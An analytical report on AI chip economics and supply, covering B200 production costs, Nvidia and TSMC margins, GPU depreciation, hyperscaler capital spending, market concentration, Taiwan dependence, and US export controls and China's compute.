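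The commitments also concentrate risk. If spending on AI fell sharply, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it couldn't use just as its sales were falling. Suppliers might then agree to renegotiate, since they would lose even more if their largest customer failed. This makes a purchase agreement weaker protection for suppliers than cash paid in advance.

### Is electricity a tighter limit?

Some analysts think power will limit AI before chips do. Bajarin told Tom's Hardware that even if the industry made all the GPUs, "we can't really house them because we don't have the gigawatts". Patel disagrees, because companies can generate power in many ways, while only ASML makes EUV machines. The three makers of large, efficient gas turbines could produce about 60 gigawatts a year, and data centres can also use smaller turbines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. These often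 cost more, but AI companies can afford them. By Patel's figures, doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 only from about $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. He also thinks batteries and backup plants could free up the 20% of US grid capacity, about 200 gigawatts, that normally sits idle outside peak hours. That looks optimistic, since it depends on difficult regulatory changes, and 200 gigawatts of computing equipment would need 240 to 260 gigawatts of supply. Labour could also be a problem. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers, and building 100 gigawatts a year at that rate would take over 400,000. Power shortages will probably delay many data centres in the next few years. But chips are more likely to set the worldwide limit by 2030, because a new power source takes much less time to build than a chip factory and its machines.

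## What do AI chips cost, and can the spending on them continue?

Nvidia sells its B200, a Blackwell chip, for about five or six times what it costs to make, and buyers still want more than the company can supply. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital expenditure of $720 to $740 billion in 2026. To earn that back with a 10% return, they need roughly $240 billion of extra revenue a year, assuming the chips last five years. Cloud sales are growing fast enough to make this plausible. But a few AI companies account for much of the demand, and in 2027 the spending could exceed the cash that the largest buyers generate.

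### What goes into a B200

A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, according to Somala's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other four rows.

| Part of the cost | Estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
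| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power parts, circuit board, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

Most of these figures are easy to check from Epoch AI's published assumptions. It prices a wafer at $17,000. About 62 dies of 800 mm² fit on a wafer, and at a 60% yield 37 of them work, so each working die costs about $460. Memory costs about $15 per gigabyte, or $2,880 in total. A failed package destroys dies and memory worth $3,800. If one package in five fails, the lost parts add about $950 to the cost of each good chip. Somala's range for this loss is $420 to $1,700, which corresponds to packaging success rates of about 90% to 69%. At the 97% success rate typical of the H100's simpler package, the loss would be about $120.

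The packaging estimate is less direct. Epoch AI starts with TSMC's packaging revenue, estimates how much came from Nvidia, and divides that share by the number of Blackwells.

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Total component spending on these chips grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. If HBM prices doubled, an Nvidia B200 would cost about $10,000 to make, and at a selling price of $37,000, Nvidia would still keep 73% of the revenue.

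Nvidia keeps about 83% of a Blackwell chip's price after subtracting the current production cost of $6,400. This overstates Nvidia's profitability, because the $6,400 leaves out research, software and networking. Nvidia also sells most Blackwells inside servers and racks, and it probably earns a lower margin on the other parts.

### What a 75% margin means

NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026. TSMC's was 66.4% for the quarter that ended in September, according to Market Business News. The price follows from the margin:

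price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

If Nvidia cut its margin from 75% to 50%, its prices would fall from four times production cost to twice production cost. Halving the price would help a buyer about as much as two years of the usual improvement in price-performance.

TSMC's margin matters much less to the final buyer. TSMC charges about $2,000 for the dies and packaging in a B200, which cost it around $670 to produce if it earns its average margin. If TSMC sold them at cost, Nvidia would save about $1,300 per chip, less than 4% of the selling price.

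Lower profit margins lead to more chips only if manufacturers can make more. Suppose Nvidia can get enough parts for two million chips and charges $40,000 each, so buyers spend $80 billion. If it halves the price, buyers spend $40 billion and still get two million chips. They would order four million at that price, but there isn't enough memory to make them. Some buyers would rent out their chips at the old rates and keep the profit Nvidia gave up.

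Over several years, the money could matter more if buyers invested it in factories. According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. In their latest quarters, Nvidia gave $28.1 billion to its shareholders, about twice the $13.8 billion that TSMC invested.

Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter, but this won't make chips cheaper. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia is absorbing higher component costs on orders it has already accepted. Its total costs would rise from about 25% of revenue to 28.5%. Nvidia then plans to raise prices, and expects a margin of 72% to 73% in its next financial year. TSMC's margin fell from 67.7% mainly because it is starting 2 nm production, and it forecasts a margin of 65% to 67% for the end of the year.

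### When does an in-house chip pay?

Google and Amazon avoid much of Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. The prices below come from Epoch AI's January 2026 data. The TPU price is an estimate of what Google pays.

| Chip | Price per chip | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.54 | $10,800 |
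| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | About $6,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | $11,700–13,000 | 2.33 | $5,000–5,600 |

Matching the arithmetic capacity of one TPUv7 with B200s would cost about $34,000, so Google saves at least $21,000 per chip. Those savings have to cover the cost of designing the TPUv7.

*Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs*, from the little-known website Live in the Future, assumes a design cost of $500 million, which is an unverified round number. At that cost, Google would need about 24,000 TPUs to break even. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so about three days of shipments would be enough. Even if the design cost $5 billion, Google would recover the money in about a month.

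Amazon saves about $5,600 per Trainium2, so it would need to buy about 89,000 of them to recover a $500 million design cost. According to Epoch AI's January data, it bought 575,000 in one quarter of 2025. That figure is uncertain, but even if it were six times too high, the savings from that quarter would cover the design cost.

A smaller buyer that needs 10,000 chips a year would take about two and a half years to recover $500 million, even if it saved as much per chip as Google does. By then Nvidia would have a much better chip. Live in the Future calculates that OpenAI could break even in 24 days, but that requires saving $21 million a day, which a company can do only once its own chips do a large part of its work.

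Comparing chips by peak arithmetic speed also exaggerates the savings. AMD's MI355X has about the same 8-bit rating as the B200 and costs nearly $10,000 less, yet Nvidia sells far more chips. Buyers evidently value Nvidia's software and networking, or at least don't want to rewrite their programs. The Google and Amazon figures also leave out the cost of the engineers who write software for the chips.

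In-house chips need the same scarce memory and packaging as Nvidia's, so they face the same supply limits. But they give the largest buyers an alternative when Nvidia raises its prices. On Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked whether the company would accept lower margins to compete with custom chips, and Colette Kress avoided answering directly.

### How long does an H100 keep its value?

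Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. A company that buys $100 billion of chips records a cost of $20 billion a year if it expects them to last five years, or $33 billion if it expects three. Its reported profits therefore depend on its estimate of how long the chips will last. Patel says that Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, puts the life of a GPU at three years or less. If Burry is right, companies that assume a longer life are overstating their profits.

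Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the server, the network, the data centre, staff, spare parts and borrowing. That adds up to about $61,000, more than twice the price of the chip. An owner who rents it out for $2.00 an hour keeps 60 cents, a gross margin of 30%. Patel gives roughly 35%, which seems to be a slip. At $1.90 an hour, a price he also mentions, the profit is 36% of the cost but 26% of the revenue.

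The margin depends heavily on how long the chip lasts. The next table uses an illustrative split of the $1.40, with 30 cents for power, staff and the building and $1.10 for equipment.

| Useful life | Cost per hour | Margin at $2.00 | Margin at $2.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.13 | −7% | 11% |
| 5 years | $1.40 | 30% | 42% |
| 7 years | $1.09 | 46% | 55% |

AI chips could have a short useful life even if they keep working. Nvidia roughly triples performance every two years while raising the price by 50 to 100%, so the rental price of an old chip has to fall for it to compete with a new one. Patel describes how the H100's hourly rate could have fallen from $2.00 in 2024 to $1.00 in 2026, once Blackwell was plentiful, and to $0.70 in 2027 with Rubin. If the rate were $1.50 in 2025 and $0.50 in 2028, the owner would earn an average of $1.14 an hour over the five years and lose money.

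Rental prices went up instead. Patel said in March 2026 that some AI labs had signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour for H100s that were already about two years old. An owner who got $2.00 an hour for two years and then $2.40 for three would average $2.24, for a margin of 38%.

Patel attributes the rise in H100 rents to scarcity. If anyone could buy unlimited Rubins, nobody would pay more for an H100 than the same work costs on a Rubin. When new chips are sold out, customers instead compare the rent with what they can earn using an H100. That amount has grown because the models have improved. Patel claims that GPT-5.4 uses fewer weights per token than GPT-4 did, so an H100 can produce more text from a much better model. OpenAI doesn't publish those figures, but algorithms have become more efficient so quickly that his general point is sound.

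The $2.40 contracts are good evidence that the H100 was still valuable in early 2026, though their prices were the highest Patel had seen, paid by companies that urgently needed capacity. They also show little about what most customers pay. More than 98% of the computing capacity of CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, is on contracts longer than three years, so the company can't raise prices on those chips. Much of the benefit of scarcity goes to customers who signed early at lower prices.

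Old chips such as the H100 would lose value if demand for AI fell or if new chips became plentiful, which could happen when more memory and logic factories open in 2027 and 2028. A power shortage could also lower their value, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. And if the best models outgrow the H100's memory, low rental prices won't make up for how slowly it runs them.

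Even then, an owner would keep an H100 running as long as the rent covered its operating costs, which are 30 cents an hour in the example. The investor could lose most of the purchase price while the chip kept adding to the world's computing power.

### What does $730 billion have to earn?

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the capital spending plans of the four largest spenders. In January 2026 they expected to spend at least $640 billion that year. The total was $720 to $745 billion by July and $720 to $740 billion in October. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered computing capacity late.

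Some of this money won't produce computing power for years. Patel says Google's budget includes deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029. But a growing share goes to chips. Microsoft now puts about 75% of its capital spending into short-lived equipment such as GPUs and CPUs, up from 50% a year earlier, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

If the same 75% applies to all four companies, $730 billion buys about $550 billion of short-lived equipment and $180 billion of buildings and other lasting assets. Suppose the lasting assets are good for 20 years, and that running the data centres and selling the service takes 30% of revenue. Then

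revenue needed per year = yearly repayment / 0.7

If investors earn no return, equipment that lasts five years costs $110 billion a year and the buildings cost $9 billion, so the companies need $170 billion in annual revenue. With a 10% return, the combined annual cost rises from $119 billion to $166 billion, and the revenue needed rises to about $240 billion.

| Life of the equipment | Revenue needed per year, no return | With a 10% return |
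|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $270 billion | $350 billion |
| 5 years | $170 billion | $240 billion |
| 7 years | $130 billion | $190 billion |

This is the extra revenue needed for one year's spending. The investments of 2025 and 2027 require additional revenue. Some of the spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

Google and Microsoft account for about half of the $730 billion, so their share of the $240 billion is around $120 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion and Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion, according to Ynet (2026). Their combined cloud revenue was $26 billion higher than a year earlier, or $105 billion at a yearly rate. That is slightly less than $120 billion, but most of it came from equipment bought before the latest increase in spending, when total quarterly spending was little more than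 half as large. So the investments seem to be paying off so far, although cloud revenue includes a lot of ordinary computing. AI can also earn money outside the cloud, for example through better advertising.

It is less clear whether the cloud companies' customers can keep paying. Patel says the biggest are OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026 he projected that Anthropic would add $60 billion of revenue over ten months and would need $40 billion of computing power to support it, or $1.50 of revenue for each dollar spent on inference. But AI labs also need compute for research. At that rate, a lab that spends as much on research compute as on inference, roughly OpenAI's split in 2025, earns only 75 cents for each dollar of compute, and it still has to pay its staff. Investors have to cover the shortfall until revenue per dollar of inference rises or research takes a smaller share of compute.

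So far, investors have been willing to fund the spending. OpenAI had just raised $110 billion when Patel spoke, and Anthropic had raised $30 billion. Each was using 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, which costs $20 to $33 billion a year to rent. Investors were much less confident a few months earlier, when doubts that OpenAI could pay for the capacity it had ordered drove down shares in Oracle and CoreWeave.

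### Cash, bonds and guarantees

Alphabet, Google's parent company, generated about $60 billion in cash from its business in the third quarter and spent $51.4 billion of it, or 85%, on capital investment, leaving $9.1 billion. It plans to invest more than $300 billion in 2027, or $75 billion a quarter. If its business kept generating cash at the same rate, Alphabet would need almost $60 billion from other sources that year. UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) puts its commitments to future purchases at $924 billion, plus $152 billion for leases that haven't started and other obligations.

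Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The Italian news site also reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could invest as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they take in. Profitable companies can borrow that much for a year or two, but they can't keep raising investment by more than half every year unless their revenue grows at a similar pace.

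Smaller cloud companies depend more on lenders. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, another specialist in AI chips, fell in October 2026, partly because investors feared that higher interest rates would make the companies' debt too expensive.

Nvidia has also taken on some of the risk. It has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. It has another $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies, under which it receives a share of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. These deals help customers with weak credit buy chips, so part of the demand for Nvidia's products now depends on Nvidia's own finances. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia might both lose a major customer and owe money on the campus.

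### How likely is a bust?

The best argument against an early bust is that buyers can't get enough chips, so some could drop out without leaving any unsold. Nvidia says demand exceeds supply, and in November 2026 it raised its revenue growth forecast for the next financial year from about 70% to 75%. Microsoft's spending fell short in the third quarter because suppliers were late.

Scarcity can also make demand look stronger than it is. Customers who fear shortages may reserve more capacity than they need, and a laboratory that pays with investors' money may not stay a customer. Supply will start to catch up with demand in 2027 and 2028. If AI revenue disappoints around that time, chip rental prices could fall just as cloud companies have the most debt and the most chips to pay for. Oracle already expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and decline in 2029.

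Alphabet and Microsoft would probably survive a bust easily, since they could stop buying chips and rely on income from their existing businesses. That would protect their shareholders but severely hurt suppliers, whose factories cost almost as much to run idle as at full capacity. A collapse in orders looks unlikely in 2027, while memory chips are still in short supply, and much more likely after that.

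Total computing power would keep growing even if orders fell. The past year's chips make up about 60% of the total, so another year of flat sales would add about 60%, compared with 150% if sales kept growing 2.5-fold. If sales halved, the total would still grow 30%. Low rental prices would make it easier for researchers and start-ups to use these chips. But frontier training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and a laboratory could keep that up for long only by taking compute away from other uses.

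### What if AI laboratories slow down on purpose?

In October 2026, as calls grew for American AI laboratories to slow their work, Zavier Wong of the trading platform eToro told the news agency AFP that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers cut back (*Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Chip orders would fall by more than the laboratories' use of compute, because orders depend on how fast that use grows. For example, a laboratory might have one unit of compute for research and one for inference, and plan to have 2.5 units of each a year later.

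| Plan | Research | Inference | Units to buy | Change in orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | – |
| Research stays flat | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −50% |
| Research stays flat, inference grows 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −83% |

The laboratory in the last row uses 25% more compute than before, yet its orders fall almost to zero. This is a real possibility because, as Patel points out, customers mostly pay for the best models. If laboratories stop releasing better ones, inference may grow more slowly too.

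The effect on chipmakers also depends on other buyers. If the laboratories that slowed down accounted for 40% of world demand (an illustrative figure), total orders would fall by 20% in the second row and 33% in the third. In a shortage, other companies would take many of those chips, and the first sign of the slowdown might be a drop in chip rental prices.

Existing contracts would delay the effect further. Patel says OpenAI has most of its capacity on five-year deals, so it would have to keep paying, and Nvidia would still have to buy the parts it has ordered. Chips would keep arriving for a year or more, so after a short pause laboratories could restart with more computing power than they had when they stopped. A long pause would leave cloud companies with expensive chips and too few customers, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary bust.

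## Who controls the supply of AI chips, and who gets to use them?

ASML sells every EUV machine, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of AI computing power. Ownership and use are less concentrated than supply. Five technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied AI laboratories probably used around 40% of the compute in operation. The leading laboratories' share is growing, so fewer developers will be able to keep up. Nearly all leading AI chips come from Taiwan, and US export controls keep most of the best ones out of China.

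### Concentration at each stage

| Stage | Leading companies | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% |
| Wafers at 3 to 5 nm | TSMC | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% |
| Chip design, by computing power | Nvidia, with Google second | Over 60% for Nvidia alone |
| Ownership of AI compute | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | 71% |
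| Use of AI compute | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | About 40% |

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts the same five companies' share at 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's model allows a rough check of Nvidia's share of design. It estimates that Nvidia had shipped 10.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by October 2025, about two thirds of the roughly 16 million that all companies had sold. That share may be slightly too high, because Epoch AI counts only chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

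Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of 100 equal companies scores 100. US merger guidelines from 2023 treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In AI chip design, Nvidia's 60% share contributes 3,600 by itself. If Google had 25% and Amazon, AMD and Huawei had 5% each, for example, the total would be 4,300. Other splits of the remaining 40% would give totals from just over 3,600, if many tiny companies shared it, to 5,200, if one company held it all.

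Ownership of AI compute is much less concentrated. Google had about a quarter of the world's total, Meta about 11%, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together about 35%. Depending on how those three divide their share, the concentration index is roughly 1,150 to 1,600. An AI laboratory can therefore choose among many cloud companies, but nearly all of them depend on TSMC for their chips.

### What keeps rivals out

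A new chip manufacturer has to spend $28 billion or more on a 2 nm factory before it knows whether it can get good yields. TSMC spreads that cost over millions of wafers and has already learned from most of the mistakes a newcomer would make.

Know-how is a bigger barrier to making EUV machines than money. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, and other major parts come from Connecticut and Europe, so a rival would have to copy a network of specialised factories. ASML also keeps improving its machines, so a rival that matched today's model in 2030 would still be behind. Patel says the price of an EUV machine has risen from about $150 million to a planned $400 million by 2028, while its speed and accuracy have more than doubled.

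Nvidia's position depends partly on CUDA, the software that developers use to program its GPUs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. CUDA is a weaker barrier for the largest buyers, who can pay engineers to work around it. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips.

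When supply is short, a company can also shut out rivals by reserving capacity early. According to Dylan Patel, Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders with TSMC well before Google and Amazon did. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the same podcast, cites a SemiAnalysis projection that Nvidia will have more than 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027. When Google asked for more wafers in late 2025, TSMC reportedly could add only 5 to 10% for 2026. Dylan Patel acknowledges that he pieced this account together from supply-chain data. But Google had already placed large orders, and Epoch AI found that its TPU shipments still grew quickly in 2026.

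Patel says TSMC would rather give wafers to Amazon's ordinary processor, Graviton, than to Trainium, because it expects steadier demand for ordinary processors. Buyers can reserve memory too. OpenAI has made very large agreements with SK Hynix and Samsung to secure HBM, according to the IEEE Communications Society's technology blog.

Cloud companies have a similar advantage over start-ups. Marciniak (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026) points out that a company with a global cloud business can reserve scarce chips and spread their cost over many services. It may also supply, invest in and compete with the same AI laboratory. Marciniak adds that rented capacity and freely available models make it easier for others to enter the market.

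### Owning chips and using them

Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. It had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of all AI compute sold. But Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and it also needs chips for tasks such as recommending videos. So its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of the total.

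OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power each laboratory was using in December 2025, in millions of H100e. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Laboratory | Compute used | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from several clouds |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
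| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mostly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own data centres |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had earlier put their use at under 4 million, out of about 16 million in operation. That total depends on chips starting to run one quarter after they are sold. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were running, which raises the three laboratories' share from 22% to 30% and the share of all five from 38% to 51%.

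Smaller AI developers and companies that run free models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media use some of the rest. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta used about half of its chips to choose posts and advertisements.

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic leave out chips that cloud companies use to sell access to the two labs' models. Microsoft, for instance, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers and shares the revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI doesn't control the chips. Epoch AI thinks including all such chips would add roughly 25% to each lab's total.

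Owners sometimes rent chips to direct competitors, so owning the most compute doesn't guarantee that a company's own laboratory will get it. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Google agreed to supply Anthropic with about a million TPUs. Google's cloud managers saw the deal as a large sale, but according to Patel, it dismayed people at DeepMind, who saw chips going to a rival.

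### How many developers can keep up?

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If both rates continued, OpenAI's share would grow by a third each year. The last column shows how many laboratories of OpenAI's size all the world's AI chips could supply.

| End of year | OpenAI's share of operating compute | Laboratories of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% | 9.2 |
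| 2026 | 15% | 6.9 |
| 2027 | 19% | 5.2 |
| 2028 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 2029 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 2030 | 46% | 2.2 |

Other users won't give up all their chips. If they keep half, the rest could supply only about two laboratories like OpenAI by 2028. That number would fall faster if the world's compute grew 2.5x a year, because OpenAI would then need 45% of all operating compute by the end of 2028.

Developers with far less compute can still make good models a few months behind the leaders, helped by better algorithms and by what the leaders have already shown to be possible. Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones, according to researchers cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. There could easily be two or three laboratories at the front and a dozen close behind.

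AI laboratories can increase their compute faster than the world total grows only by taking a larger share of it, so they can't do this indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, so taking all of it would have given them about 5.5 times as much. If they started from a combined 20% and grew 4x a year while world compute grew 3x, they would reach 80% in just under five years. Google and Meta are unlikely to let that happen. If the two laboratories can get at most half of the world's compute, they would reach that limit in a little over three years, or in about two if world compute grows 2.5x a year.

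After that, they could keep quadrupling only if total compute quadrupled too. Compute per dollar is rising about 50% a year, so spending would have to grow 2.7-fold annually. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, so that growth rate would require $2.7 trillion in 2028 and over $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch argues that such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the whole economy.

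OpenAI may already be planning for slower growth. It expects its power capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5x a year from 2025, compared with 3x a year before. Its computing power would grow somewhat faster than its power capacity, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

### Dependence on Taiwan

An earthquake, blockade or war in Taiwan could stop most AI chip production. TSMC is building 13 of its roughly 20 new factories there. Its Arizona site should begin 3 nm production in 2027, but even a large factory, making 50,000 wafers a month, would replace less than a third of TSMC's 3 nm capacity as of spring 2026. TSMC will also have to send Arizona dies that need CoWoS packaging elsewhere until it offers CoWoS in Arizona.

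The US government has tried to reduce this dependence. A 2022 law set aside $52 billion for American chip production, according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). Even if TSMC, Intel and Samsung had spent all of it on 2 nm factories, which cost $28 billion each, it would have paid for fewer than two, so most of the money for new factories has to come from the companies themselves.

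Existing data centres would keep running if chip shipments stopped. By the end of 2025, about 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold and 16 million were running. If shipments had stopped then, companies could have increased their operating compute by 25% by installing the other 4 million. After that, growth would have nearly stopped until factories elsewhere could take over, which would probably have taken years. AI companies could outbid phone makers for wafers from Samsung and Intel, which also have advanced factories, but they would first have to redesign their chips for a different process.

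A crisis over Taiwan would hurt China too. Using tables of what industries buy from one another, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. This gives the Chinese government a strong economic reason to avoid a crisis, although governments don't always put economic interests first.

### What US export controls now cover

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it tightened the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains. The Biden administration extended licensing requirements worldwide in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the new rule.

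US officials rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number processed. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 15,800. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which ended the presumption that it would refuse export licences for H200-class chips. BIS now considers applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of about 40,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

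Few of the AI chips that the US approved for sale to China were delivered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of licensing data in November. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the government approved 879,000, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. No H200s had arrived by May, and an official said in July that there had been very few shipments, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

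Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent the chips they couldn't import. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would take about 27 years to train a model like Grok 4.

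The limit covers groups of linked data centres as well as single ones. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a centre needs permission if it later starts serving such customers with chips it already has. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. A Chinese company might still rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train one large model that way.

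The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule formally cancels most of the unenforced 2025 rule.

The remote-access limits exempt chips that run commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products. This exemption could be hard to police because Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, run these systems and also develop advanced AI models, and the same chips can do both jobs.

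Enforcement of US export controls has been limited. Mint reports that only eight US enforcement officers worked abroad in 2025, with one for all of Southeast Asia. There should be 20 by the end of 2026, and there could be 65 a year later if Congress funds them. One company allegedly sent servers to China and showed an officer dummies carrying stickers peeled off the real ones. Congress is considering a law that would require chips to report their location. Nvidia opposes the bill, although it already offers customers software that can report a chip's location.

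### How much computing power does China have?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

Smuggled chips are a large part of China's supply. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and press investigations of smuggled chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Many cases go undetected, so its *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also look suspicious. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

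Epoch AI says 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million is probably higher mostly because it includes rented chips. Mint reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China gets about 24% of its AI compute from remote access and 22% from smuggling. Subtracting the 24% for remote access from ChinaTalk's figure leaves 2.1 million, which is close to Epoch AI's implied total.

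If the new rule ended all remote access, Chinese companies would lose roughly 670,000 H100e of computing capacity by these estimates. American laboratories could rent much of that capacity, because the chips would still be in Malaysia and its neighbours and their owners would need new customers. That would be a one-time gain equal to nearly 40% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Some owners might smuggle their chips into China instead.

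### What Huawei can make

China's main AI chip designer is Huawei, whose accelerators are called Ascend. The country's largest foundry is SMIC, and its leading DRAM maker is CXMT. Three estimates put Huawei's output far below American production. The first two compare Huawei's computing power with Nvidia's, and the third with total US production.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
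| Council on Foreign Relations | 5% | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | – | Under 4% | About 1% in 2028, without foreign memory |
| Institute for Progress | – | 1–2% | – |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately makes generous assumptions, including that Huawei will make two million chips in 2026. Forkast, a news site, says Huawei may struggle to make even one million because it lacks memory. Halving the number of chips would lower the 4% estimate to 2%, the top of the Institute for Progress range that Feith cites in an article for the Hudson Institute, another American think tank.

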